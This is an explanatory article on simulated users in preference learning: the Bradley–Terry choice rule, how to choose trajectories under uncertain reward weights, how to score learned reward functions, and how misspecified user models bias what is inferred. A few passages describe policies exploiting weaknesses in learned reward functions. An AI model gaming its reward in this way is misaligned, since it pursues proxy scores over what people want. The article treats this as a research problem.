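# Simulated users in preference learning: choosing the best trajectory for a user model, and how well such models stand in for human raters

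## What a user model is and what it is used for

Preference learning is a family of methods for training computer systems from people's choices. Researchers show a person two pieces of behaviour, ask which is better, and infer from many such answers what the person wants. The approach suits goals that people recognise easily but struggle to write down as a formula, such as a good backflip by a simulated robot or a helpful reply from a chatbot. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two papers that proposed it independently in 2011. Its best-known use is tuning large language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

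People answer slowly and expect to be paid, so much of the research replaces them with a user model, which is an explicit account of what a user wants and how the user answers questions about it. A simulated user is a user model that runs in place of a person to give labels, hold a conversation or grade results. Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) observe in *PRISM-X* that researchers working on personalised chatbots typically test their methods on simulated users and leave out the people the methods should serve. Such an experiment measures how well a method serves the user model, not necessarily how well it serves people.

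### The preference-learning loop

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step, the system observes a state, such as the position of a robot's joints, and takes an action. A trajectory is a sequence of these states and actions, such as a robot's movement, a stretch of game play or a whole conversation. A segment is a short continuous piece of a trajectory. A reward function scores how good a trajectory is, usually by scoring each step and adding up the scores. A policy is the rule the system uses to pick its actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a language model's finished text is also a trajectory, since the model writes it token by token (a token is a word or part of one).

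Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the loop the shape it still has. They trained simulated robots and Atari players that never saw the true reward for their task. The steps run as follows:

1. The current policy acts and produces trajectories.
2. The program picks pairs of segments and shows them to a person, who says which is better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
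3. A learning algorithm fits a reward function to all the answers so far.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that it earns more of the predicted reward, and the cycle starts again.

The clips lasted one to two seconds. Contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair, and a whole experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. A reward function fitted to their few hundred or few thousand answers scored the rest, which amounted to millions of steps.

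Repeating the loop also matters, because a policy heavily trained against a fixed reward function can find behaviour that scores well but that the person would dislike. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons as the policy changed kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the reward function.

Some methods skip part of the loop. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from an unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a framework for testing these methods on language models, set n at 1,024. Direct preference optimisation trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, and its reward function is only implicit in the mathematics.

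### The Bradley–Terry rule

To get from answers to reward numbers, a method needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is a choice rule that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a user prefers trajectory B to trajectory A:

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\beta\,[R(B) - R(A)]\right)}$$

$R(A)$ and $R(B)$ are the rewards of the two trajectories under the user's own reward function. The rationality constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the user picks the one with the higher reward.

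A passenger in a self-driving car might value each minute saved at 1 and each hard braking at −2. Ride A saves three minutes and brakes hard once, so its reward is 3 − 2 = 1. Ride B saves two minutes and never brakes hard, so its reward is 2, which is 1 more than A's. At $\beta = 1$ the passenger chooses B with probability $1/(1+e^{-1})$, about 73%, and at $\beta = 5$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-5})$, about 99%. At $\beta = 0$ the passenger is equally likely to choose either ride, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability of choosing B approaches 1. A simulated user that always chooses the option with the higher reward is called an oracle teacher.

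The rewards affect the choice probabilities only through their difference, so adding 10 to both rides' rewards leaves the probabilities unchanged. Doubling every reward while halving $\beta$ also leaves them unchanged. Comparisons therefore don't determine the zero point or the unit of the reward scale, which is why Christiano and colleagues rescaled their fitted rewards to a fixed mean and spread. They compare the rule to the Elo ratings used in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

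Training adjusts the reward function to bring the predicted probabilities close to the answers people gave. Each answer adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule assigned to it, and training lowers the total penalty. If the current function scores B one unit higher than A (with $\beta = 1$), a choice of B adds 0.31 and a choice of A adds 1.31.

Some unreliability in the user's answers helps the learner. An oracle teacher prefers B whether the gap is 0.1 or 10, so the learner finds out only which option is better. A user at $\beta = 1$ picks B about 52% of the time at a gap of 0.1 and practically always at a gap of 10, so how often the user picks A gives information about how much better B is. Kaufmann and colleagues make this point in their survey, where they also report that labellers for an instruction-following language model agreed with each other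 about 73% of the time. This agreement rate is a different quantity from the passenger's 73%. Two raters who each independently pick the better text 84% of the time agree in 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 73% of cases. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, if all pairs are equally far apart, this corresponds to a reward gap of about 1.7 at $\beta = 1$.

People may not choose this way. They make mistakes for reasons unrelated to how close the options are, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random, which caps the predicted probability of choosing the better option at 95% however large the gap. Other departures from the model are harder to correct for. Kaufmann and colleagues collect psychological findings that preferences often form during the questioning and that they shift with the wording and order of the questions. Researchers use the term "misspecification" for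 a mismatch between the user model a method assumes and the way a person actually answers.

### Target, labeller and judge

A user model can be used in three ways. As a target, it defines what the system should aim for. For example, a planner given the passenger's values looks for the ride with the highest reward. As a labeller, it answers the comparison questions that a learning method would otherwise put to a person. As a judge, it grades the behaviour that the method produced.

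A user model that serves as a target needs only a reward function, since the best ride is the same at $\beta = 1$ and at $\beta = 5$. One that serves as a labeller also needs a choice rule. In *APReL*, a software library for teaching robots from comparisons, Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh (2021) use "user model" for the part that turns a query and a reward function into probabilities of each answer. In its wider sense, the term also covers the reward function. They also distinguish the assumed human from the actual one. The program uses the assumed human to update its beliefs and choose its questions, but the answers come from the actual human, who may differ from the assumed one.

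*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the common way to use a user model for labelling. The experimenter fixes a hidden reward function and draws each label from the Bradley–Terry rule; the learner sees the labels but never the rewards. The hidden function can then be used to evaluate the trained policy. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, divides the true reward this policy earns by the true reward earned by a policy trained on that reward directly. This ratio, the normalised return, is 1 when the two policies earn the same amount.

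Experiments often use the same simulated user for both training and evaluation. Dubois and colleagues built a pool of 13 simulated annotators from language models and used it both to label training pairs and to compute win rates, the share of cases in which an annotator prefers a system's answer to that of a fixed reference system. For training, they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. They left the flips out of the evaluation because flipping a quarter of the labels turns a win rate $w$ into $0.25 + 0.5w$, which moves all win rates towards 50% without changing the systems' ranking.

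Using the same simulated annotators to label training data and grade the results can hide their biases. If they favour long answers more than people do, training pushes systems towards long answers, and those answers then get high grades. More simulation with the same annotators cannot expose the error, so Dubois and colleagues also ran the same methods on human labels with human grading.

Simulated users also take different forms. In the simplest, a researcher writes a reward function and a choice rule, and a program computes the answers from them. The scripted teachers of Lee and colleagues work this way, with optional lapses, for example mistakes and skipped questions. Another form is a trained scoring model, the output of step 3 in the loop. It is a neural network fitted to earlier comparisons, and researchers use it in place of the people who made them. The newest form is a language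 model given written instructions to judge as a user would, sometimes with a persona, which is a description of the person it should act as. Kirk and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each participant's demographic details and own statements about values and desired AI behaviour. Models that also process images can label robot footage in the same way, as in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026).

Researchers can read the reward function directly if the user model is a formula, but if it is a prompted language model, they have to infer any reward function from its answers, much as they would with a person.

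### Why researchers simulate users

The first reason to use simulated users is cost. Dubois and colleagues paid $6 for 1,000 simulated annotations, about a fiftieth of the price of human ones. Kirk and colleagues paid the 530 participants in their experiment £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or roughly £5,500 in total. A research group can afford that for one final comparison of four models, but not easily for every setting it tries beforehand.

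Speed matters just as much during development. An oracle teacher replies at once, while a contractor needs several seconds per pair and has to be at the screen when the question comes up. People also tire, learn the task and change their minds, whereas a formula with a fixed random seed gives the same answers on every run, so a second laboratory can repeat the experiment exactly.

The remaining advantage of a user model defined by a formula is that its true reward function is known, so experimenters can use it to compute how far the final policy falls short. They cannot measure this shortfall with people, because nobody has access to a person's true reward function. Lee and colleagues give this as a reason for building their benchmark on simulated teachers. Prompted language models are cheap and fast, but they lack this advantage because there is no true reward function to check the outcome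 against.

### Score, ranking and individual answers

Researchers who ask whether a result on simulated users transfers to people may be asking whether the simulated user gives the same score as people, ranks methods in the same order, or gives the same answer as a particular person. A simulated user may do one of these without doing another.

Suppose people prefer system A's replies to a reference system's 50% of the time and system B's 55% of the time, while the rates for a simulated user are 60% and 75%. The simulated rates are 10 and 20 points too high, but they rank the two systems correctly. The ranking may be enough for a researcher choosing between A and B, but not for a company that wants to know how many customers will be satisfied. Dubois and colleagues use the ranking standard, defining success for their framework as agreement between simulated and human rankings of methods.

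A simulated user's ranking of systems is also usually partly right. *AutoSim* (2026) tests a simulated user for conversational search by comparing its ranking of fourteen systems with the ranking by assessors at NIST, the US standards institute. The agreement is 0.65 on Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. With no ties, that means about 75 of the 91 pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings. Such a simulation is likely to order two methods as human assessors would if the gap between them is large, but may not if it is narrow.

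Agreement with a particular person is the hardest of the tests. Suppose 60 people in 100 like short answers and 40 like long ones, and a simulation assigns the same 60–40 split at random to 100 stand-ins. It gets the overall split and the ranking of short above long exactly right, but when each stand-in is paired with a real person, their preferences match only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Kirk and colleagues found a similar gap with real participants. Their simulated users reproduced the overall standing of four chatbots with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99, but picked out a given participant's favourite in only 32% to 40% of trials, when random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite in 69% of trials. Personalisation depends on matching individuals, and so does tutoring, where *SimulatorArena* (2025) checks whether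 a simulated student gets the final answer right when the real student does.

An overall test of whether a simulated user behaves like a person can be a poor guide to how useful it is for evaluation. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) examined this with simulated users of search engines. A standard check of realism trains a classifier to tell simulated sessions from real ones. Across 48 simulator runs, the classifier's success had almost no relation to how well the simulator ranked search systems (a correlation of 0.09). Narrower comparisons were more closely related to ranking quality. For example, simulators that were closer to real users in how far down the results they clicked tended to rank systems better (a correlation of magnitude 0.43). The search systems were artificial ones of graded quality, and the reference ranking came from stored relevance judgements, so the exact figures may not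 carry over to live products.

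## How the best trajectory is chosen for a given user model

A user model that serves as a target turns the choice of behaviour into an optimisation problem. Robotics researchers usually write the reward as a weighted sum. A feature vector $\phi(\xi)$ describes the trajectory $\xi$ in a few numbers, such as how far a car got and how close it came to other cars, and a weight vector $w$ gives the value that the user places on each. The best trajectory is

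$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi \in \Xi}\; w \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

where $\Xi$ is the set of trajectories the robot could follow. The dot stands for multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results.

For example, a car merging into traffic could push ahead (A), merge at a moderate pace (B) or hang back (C). The simulated user's weights, $w^* = (0.6, -0.8)$, reward progress and penalize closeness to other cars.

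| Trajectory | Progress | Closeness | Reward under $w^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 − 0.48 = 0.06 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 |

The best trajectory for this user is B. Doubling both weights would double every reward without changing which trajectory is best, so the choice depends only on the ratio of the penalty on closeness to the weight on progress, which is 1.33 here. B beats A when the ratio is above 0.75 and beats C when it is below 1.5, so every user with a ratio between those values gets B. This matters later for judging an estimate of the weights.

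### Searching for the maximum

A program can score every trajectory when there are only three, but a real car has a continuum of possible trajectories, so the program needs a way to search them.

The simplest way is to score every trajectory in a fixed library, which APReL, the software library by Bıyık and colleagues, does by default. The program computes the features once, so scoring with a new weight vector takes only a few multiplications per trajectory. This method can miss better trajectories outside the library. If the library didn't include B, the program would return C and report no loss, because C is the best of the trajectories it compared.

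Sampling produces new candidates for each problem and keeps the best one, as best-of-n sampling does with a language model's answers. Three hundred independent samples have a 95% chance of including one from the top 1% of what the sampler produces. That top 1% may still be bad driving if the sampler steers at random. A manoeuvre that needs the right choice between two actions at each of 20 steps turns up about once in a million random tries. (Dialogue systems can sample too, by simulating the rest of the conversation after each candidate reply.)

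Numerical optimisation starts from one trajectory and repeatedly adjusts the steering and acceleration to raise the reward. It stops when no small change helps, even though a very different trajectory may score higher. For example, a car that starts out passing an obstacle on the left may never find the better route on the right if every path in between hits the obstacle. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, ran the standard optimiser L-BFGS from ten random starting points and kept the best result. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, used the same optimiser on a driving task and found that it sometimes returned inferior paths. They therefore kept a table of paths sampled beforehand and used one of those whenever it scored better.

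Some problems can be solved exactly. In another of their experiments, a mobile robot moved over a lattice, a fixed network of positions and permitted moves, where a planner can always find the optimal path in reasonable time. The planner still misses any better path that leaves the lattice.

Search errors are easy to confuse with errors in the user model. If the optimiser fails on the true weights, the "optimal" trajectory used as the reference scores below the true optimum, and a trajectory chosen with inaccurate estimated weights can match or beat it. No search can make up for a feature missing from the user model. When Katz and colleagues let a neural network learn one extra feature from each driver's choices, the model predicted held-out choices better for 14 of their 15 participants.

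### Choosing when the weights are uncertain

After asking a few questions, a learner has a posterior (a probability for each candidate weight vector given the answers so far) rather than a single weight vector. It must still pick one trajectory.

Suppose two candidate users remain for the merging car. One is a cautious user with weights (0.5, −0.866), whose favourite trajectory is C. The other is a hurried user with weights (0.96, −0.28), whose favourite is A. A trajectory's regret for a user is the reward that user loses by getting it instead of their favourite.

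| Trajectory | Regret if the user is cautious | Regret if the user is hurried | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| C | 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

One rule is to plan for the most probable candidate. If the learner is 60% sure that the user is cautious, it picks C and has a 40% chance of losing 0.41, for an expected regret of 0.16. This rule can never pick B, because neither user likes B best. It ignores that B is nearly as good as C for the cautious user and far better than C for the hurried one.

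Planning for the average of the posterior uses that information. The average weights are (0.68, −0.63), the ratio is 0.92, and the choice is B, with an expected regret of 0.08. Averaging works here because the reward is linear in the weights:

$$\mathbb{E}[w \cdot \phi(\xi)] = \mathbb{E}[w] \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

The trajectory that is best for the average weights therefore also has the highest expected reward. With a neural-network reward, the two trajectories can differ, so a program has to average the predicted rewards instead of the parameters. In the example, A has the highest expected reward when the probability of a cautious user is below about 47%, B when it is between about 47% and 91%, and C when it is above about 91%.

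The third rule is to choose the trajectory with the least bad worst case, which is shown in the last column of the table. That trajectory is B at every probability. The cautious user loses only 0.02 with B, but in other problems the loss from following this rule can be large, because a candidate that the answers have almost ruled out counts as much as a likely one until somebody drops it.

The last two rules also depend on a convention for scaling each user's reward. Comparisons don't determine this scale, so a learner could just as well double the hurried user's weights. The average would then lean further towards A, and the regrets in the hurried column would double. Wilde and colleagues fix the scale by assumption, giving all their simulated users weight vectors of length 1. Dividing regret by the best achievable reward also removes the effect of scale, provided the rewards are all positive.

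### Questions built from rival optima

The regret table also suggests what to ask next. The costliest possible mistake is to give C to a hurried user, so a comparison between A and C is worth more than one between B and C. Wilde and colleagues built their maximum-regret method on this idea:

1. Draw a set of candidate weight vectors at random and compute the optimal path for each. They used 200 candidates in the driving tasks, which gives 40,000 ordered pairs.
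2. For each pair, add up the regret of giving each candidate the other's path, then multiply by the probabilities of both candidates.
3. Show the user the two paths from the pair with the highest score.
4. Update the probabilities with the answer, and repeat.
5. After the last question, return the path that is optimal for the average weights.

In symbols, step 2 scores a pair as

$$P(w_P)\,P(w_Q)\,\big[\,r(w_P, w_Q) + r(w_Q, w_P)\,\big]$$

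where $r(w_P, w_Q)$ is the regret of a user with weights $w_Q$ who receives the path that is optimal for $w_P$. Wilde and colleagues compute it as a ratio. The differences used in the table lead to the same questions in this example.

Suppose the merging car has three equally likely candidate user models: the cautious user, the hurried user and the true $w^*$. The summed regrets are 0.63 for the pair A and C, 0.32 for A and B, and 0.04 for B and C, so the program presents A and C first. An oracle teacher with weights $w^*$ chooses C. If the program treats answers as right 85% of the time, the hurried user's probability falls from 33% to 8%. A mistake about that user would still cause so much regret that the program presents A and C again. After the teacher chooses C a second time, the program presents B and C, the teacher chooses B, and the program returns B.

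It would never ask a question to separate $w^*$ from, say, (0.75, −0.66), because both lead to B and the regret between them is zero. This is the main difference from the information-gain method, the comparison method in Wilde and colleagues' experiments, which picks questions to reduce uncertainty about the weights themselves and can ask about differences that don't change the path.

How much the maximum-regret method helps depends on the task. Wilde and colleagues ran 200 simulated trials of ten questions each. On a driving task with four features, the maximum-regret and information-gain methods ended level, though the maximum-regret method learned faster in the middle rounds. It did clearly better when they added more features. In the mobile-robot task, which has 19 features, it found the optimal path in nearly all trials after five questions, while the information-gain method's paths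 were still about 15% worse than the optimum on average after eight. Neither method recovered the weights well in that task. The maximum-regret questions were also easier to answer. In the four-feature task, the simulated user gave the answer that matched its own reward function with an average probability of 0.94, against 0.84 for the information-gain method. It errs less often on the maximum-regret questions because two paths with a large regret between them are far apart in reward.

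That last advantage arises partly because the simulated user's errors depend only on the reward gap, and a real person's may not. The learner still worked when it assumed a slightly wrong choice rule (85% accuracy, whatever the gap), but a real user might depart further from the assumed rule.

Trajectories that are optimal for some user also have the advantage of looking sensible. Katz and colleagues show a question from the information-gain method in which the user chooses between a car that repeatedly crashes into another and one that leaves the road and drives backwards. Such a pair is informative about the weights, but few people have useful opinions about it. Like Wilde and colleagues, they build their questions from the optimal trajectories of two likely candidates, but they look for candidates whose weights are far apart rather than for high regret.

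Even a well-chosen comparison gives at most one bit of information. If a user who makes no errors prefers C to A, the learner can discard all weights with a ratio below 1 but learns nothing about the rest. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) replace the choice with a slider on which the user shows how strongly they prefer one path. Unless the user moves the slider all the way to one end, each answer gives an equation instead of an inequality. They prove that if the user makes no errors and the questions are the same, the worst remaining estimate is no worse than with plain choices. They also tested the slider in simulation, with people and on a real robot.

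### Three ways to score an estimate

An experimenter can compare a simulated user's weights with the learner's estimate $\hat w$. The traditional measure in robotics is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\hat w \cdot w^*}{\lVert \hat w \rVert\, \lVert w^* \rVert}$$

It is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The alternative is to plan with $\hat w$ and compute the regret of the resulting trajectory under $w^*$. Two estimates for the merging car show how far these can diverge. (The first has the same weights as the cautious user above.)

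| Estimate | Ratio | Alignment | Choice | Regret | Rank agreement | Regret if B is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.866) | 1.73 | 0.993 | C | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0 |
| (0.75, −0.66) | 0.88 | 0.979 | B | 0 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The first estimate is closer to the true weights but gives the worse trajectory. The true ratio of 1.33 is near the upper end of B's range, so a small overestimate falls in C's range, while a larger underestimate stays in B's. Alignment does not depend on where these ranges meet.

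Regret is not the only thing that matters, because it depends on which options are available. Suppose a lorry blocks option B. The first estimate still picks C, which is now the user's favourite. The second estimate, which scored perfectly when B was available, ranks A above C and loses 0.12, six times the first estimate's earlier loss.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, make both complaints in general form. In one of their examples, a robot drives along smooth curves and trades path length against jerkiness. The user weights the two equally, and two estimates of those weights err by the same amount in opposite directions, so both have an alignment of 0.98. Their regrets are 0.08 and 0.52 for one goal location but 0.17 and 0 for another, so which estimate is better depends on the goal. They also prove that an alignment below 1, however close, puts no limit on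 the reward lost, and that near-perfect reward on a training task guarantees nothing about reward on a test task.

Worst cases can be rare, so they also tested these measures on randomly generated problems in three robot domains. An estimate's alignment had an average correlation of 0.41 to 0.45 with the share of the achievable reward it collected. For individual users on individual problems, the correlation ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. Reward on a training problem predicted reward on a test problem about as poorly in two of the domains (0.44 and 0.48), but well in the third, a drink-serving robot arm (0.80).

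The earlier study by Wilde, Kulić and Smith found more support for regret. On their driving task, the error of the path in training correlated at 0.92 with its error in new scenes, compared with 0.28 for the error of the weights. The new scenes differed only in where the other car started, which probably explains much of the gap. In the mobile-robot task, where each weight concerned one area of the floor, neither measure predicted error on new routes. To find out whether a user model will work in other situations, an experimenter therefore has to measure regret in several of them.

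The column for rank agreement uses a newer measure. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the ranking that a reward function gives them. It is a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

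$P$ counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and $Q$ counts those in opposite orders. $X_0$ and $Y_0$ count the pairs tied in only one of the rankings. Each estimate for the merging car gets one pair of three wrong, so both score (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33, although the two mistakes affect the user differently. The first swaps B and C, which makes the user worse off immediately. The second swaps A and C, which does no harm until B disappears.

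The coefficient has a large practical advantage over the other measures because it needs only a person's ranking and no true reward function. In one of Muslimani and colleagues' examples, a reward function gives 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A drive with a 10% chance of crashing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is more than staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward function therefore misorders one of the six pairs that these four options form, which gives a coefficient of 0.67, and the designer can see from the person's ranking which pair is wrong.

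A person can't rank thousands of trajectories, but a small set may be enough. In a small grid world where an agent looks for food and water, coefficients from 12 trajectories correlated strongly with those from 1,200. Muslimani and colleagues then asked 11 reinforcement-learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions on behalf of a domain expert. The expert was a simulated user, whose ranking of the 12 trajectories came from the task's own scoring rule. The practitioners picked the reward function that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficients. The study therefore shows that people can use the coefficient when the ranking behind it is sound, but not how well the coefficient works with the rankings that human experts would give.

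Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, used the coefficient as their main measure. Their method learns a reward function from preferences between imagined trajectories, lists of feature values that no system has produced. They tested it without human labellers on pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, and computed the coefficient over 500 trajectories per task. In one insulin task, the coefficient was 0.85 when a language model labelled preferences from a written description of the goals, and 0.27 when a model wrote the reward function directly from the same description. In one traffic task, the direct approach did better.

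They didn't use regret because they couldn't compute it. Finding an optimal policy for tasks this long is intractable, and even training an ordinary one takes a lot of compute. They add that the coefficient reflects the whole ranking, while a trained policy's performance reflects only the top of it.

Choosing a trajectory, though, depends on the top of the ranking. Five hundred trajectories form 124,750 pairs. If a reward function ranks the worst trajectory first and all the others correctly, it gets 499 pairs wrong and still scores 0.992. A planner that used it would pick the worst trajectory. Optimisation makes such failures more likely than chance because it searches for behaviour that the reward function overrates, including behaviour unlike anything in the evaluation set.

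In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found that a reward function can seem sound when judged with the policy trained alongside it, yet fail to train a new policy from scratch. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) proved that a low enough error on test data guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed error level, regret can still be high under some realistic data distributions.

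*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) defines a distance between reward functions, called EPIC, that can be used to assess regret without training a policy. The paper proves a bound showing that a small EPIC distance from the true reward function implies low regret. Computing this distance requires the true reward function, so this approach suits only simulated users. The measure can also guide which questions users are asked. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) picks comparisons to improve whichever measure the experimenter names, such as EPIC or the accuracy of predicted answers.

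Experimenters can't compute regret or alignment for a real person, but they can still compute rank agreement or check how well the user model predicts answers to questions it hasn't seen. Wilde and Alonso-Mora point out that predictive measures depend on the set of validation questions. For example, a user model that perfectly predicts a passenger's choices between A and C may never have been tested on a question about B.

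## Mathematical results on wrong user models

If a learner assumes one choice rule but people answer by another, it will attribute the difference to their reward function, and more answers of the same kind will make it more confident in the wrong reward function. Experiments with people can't easily measure this error because a person's true reward function is unknown. A proof can specify both the reward function and the behaviour, then derive what a learner with the wrong user model would conclude.

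### How errors about the user become errors in the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether a nearly correct model of the user leads to a nearly correct reward function. They studied learning from demonstrations, where a person performs the task and the learner picks the reward parameters that make the person's actions most probable under its assumed user model. The setting also covers comparisons if the pair shown is treated as the state and the person's answer as the action.

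The reward error is the squared distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones. The model error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of actual to predicted probability, averaged over the person's actions. The divergence is zero when the probabilities match, and 0.026 when a person picks B 80% of the time and the model predicts 70%.

The paper's first result is discouraging because it shows that, for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, a possible user can behave arbitrarily close to the model and still produce a reward error more than half the largest possible. In the paper's example, the user picks a number between 0 and 1, and a parameter on the same scale determines whether they like low or high numbers. The learner sees the user pick 1 and infers a parameter near 1. The user's actual parameter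 is near 0, but they greatly overrate numbers in a tiny interval around 1. Narrowing this interval reduces its effect on the user's overall behaviour, but the learner still infers a parameter near 1.

This user is contrived. The bias has to fall exactly on the actions that the learner observed, and the user would almost never pick a number from such a narrow interval. Hong and colleagues rule out such cases with two assumptions:

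1. Under the true model of the person, the data single out one set of reward parameters. (They call this assumption "rather strong".)
2. The logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere with a curvature of at least some constant $c > 0$. An action that becomes less likely as a parameter rises therefore can't become more likely again as it rises further.

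The expected reward error is then at most proportional to the model error:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred parameters and $\theta^*$ is the true parameters. The person's actual behaviour is $\pi^*$ and the assumed model of it is $\tilde\pi$, both at the true parameters. The average on the right is over the states the person visits.

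With plenty of data, the reason is fairly simple. No model can predict the person's actions better on average than their actual probabilities do, and the assumed model with the true parameters does worse by exactly the KL divergence. The inferred parameters can therefore fit better than the true ones by at most this amount. If the true parameters are a distance $d$ from the inferred ones, the curvature means they fit worse by at least $cd^2/2$, so $cd^2/2$ is at most the KL divergence.

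For example, suppose a user compares two options that differ by one unit on a single feature. The user's weight on it is 1.39, so at $\beta = 1$ they pick the better option 80% of the time. The learner assumes a less reliable user with $\beta = 0.61$, for whom the same weight would give 70%. To explain the 80%, it infers a weight of 2.27, an error of 0.88. The curvature over this range is at least 0.06, and the bound on the error is 0.93. With only one feature, this mistake wouldn't change the best trajectory. With several, it could if the user were more reliable about some features than about others, because the learner would then get the ratio of the weights wrong.

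The second assumption can fail for sensible users. Hong and colleagues give a small grid in which going up is the best move when the reward parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. The bound can also be too loose to use. They show that if a person misjudges how actions affect the world, the model error is at most $2|A|R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the size of the misjudgement, where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which sets the weight given to later rewards. With the values from their gridworlds (five actions, a top reward of 3 and $\gamma = 0.98$), the multiplier is 75,000.

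The experiments were more encouraging than that number. In three gridworlds, the simulated users underestimated the chance of slipping or planned too short-sightedly. In Lunar Lander, a game about steering a craft onto a landing pad, they misjudged the thrusters or were still learning. In all of these experiments, small errors in the user model went with small reward errors.

They also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching an off-centre pad. They trained a policy to imitate these games, then moved the assumed model step by step from a near-optimal player towards the imitation. The error in the inferred pad position fell as the model improved, so at least one bias of real people doesn't behave like the adversarial one. The evidence is weaker for individuals, because the "true human" here is one policy fitted to all ten players,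 which makes it a simulated user too. Moving the assumed model towards this policy also improves it in every respect at once, whereas a researcher who corrects one bias and leaves another may see less steady progress.

### Mistakes about the available options

A user model also contains an assumption about what the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs concludes that they like flashy packaging and high prices.

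The learner can even infer the opposite of the truth. Suppose a person wants to avoid lava, but the only paths they can demonstrate cross 8 or 9 squares of it. They choose the path with 8. The learner's model wrongly lists their options as paths with 8, 4 or 2 squares. The learner compares two possible users, one who loses a point per lava square and one who gains a point, by computing how likely each would be to choose the path with 8 (at $\beta = 1$).

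| Possible user | Actual options (8 or 9) | Assumed options (8, 4 or 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes lava | 73% | 0.2% |
| Likes lava | 27% | 98% |

If both users were equally likely beforehand, a learner given the actual options would assign a 73% probability to the person disliking lava, while the mistaken learner assigns a 99.8% probability to the person liking it. Freedman and colleagues ran a version in which the person also wanted a short path. The chosen path was the longest in the assumed set and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked long paths and lava.

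The reversal requires the person's choice to be the worst option in the learner's assumed set. In randomised simulations, the type of mistake that allows this had an average regret of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7, while no other type in the comparison exceeded 1.7. Median regret was zero for every type, so most mistakes about the options did no harm.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since a larger set is more likely to include something worse than what the person chose. This isn't always safe. In another of their simulations, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed the person could also have chosen a path that avoided the lava and stopped elsewhere. The robot treated the fact that the person didn't choose that path as evidence about what they wanted, and its regret was 0.67.

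Comparison questions largely avoid the problem because the program supplies both options. The problem can return if raters overlook part of what they are shown, for example by reading only the start of a long answer.

### Biases that inform and biases that mislead

A user's errors can help a learner infer what the user wants. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated users with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and random noise. They measured how much probability the learner gave to the true reward function after watching the user act. When the learner knew the user's bias, seven of the eight kinds, at a suitable strength, led to better inference than perfect rationality did.

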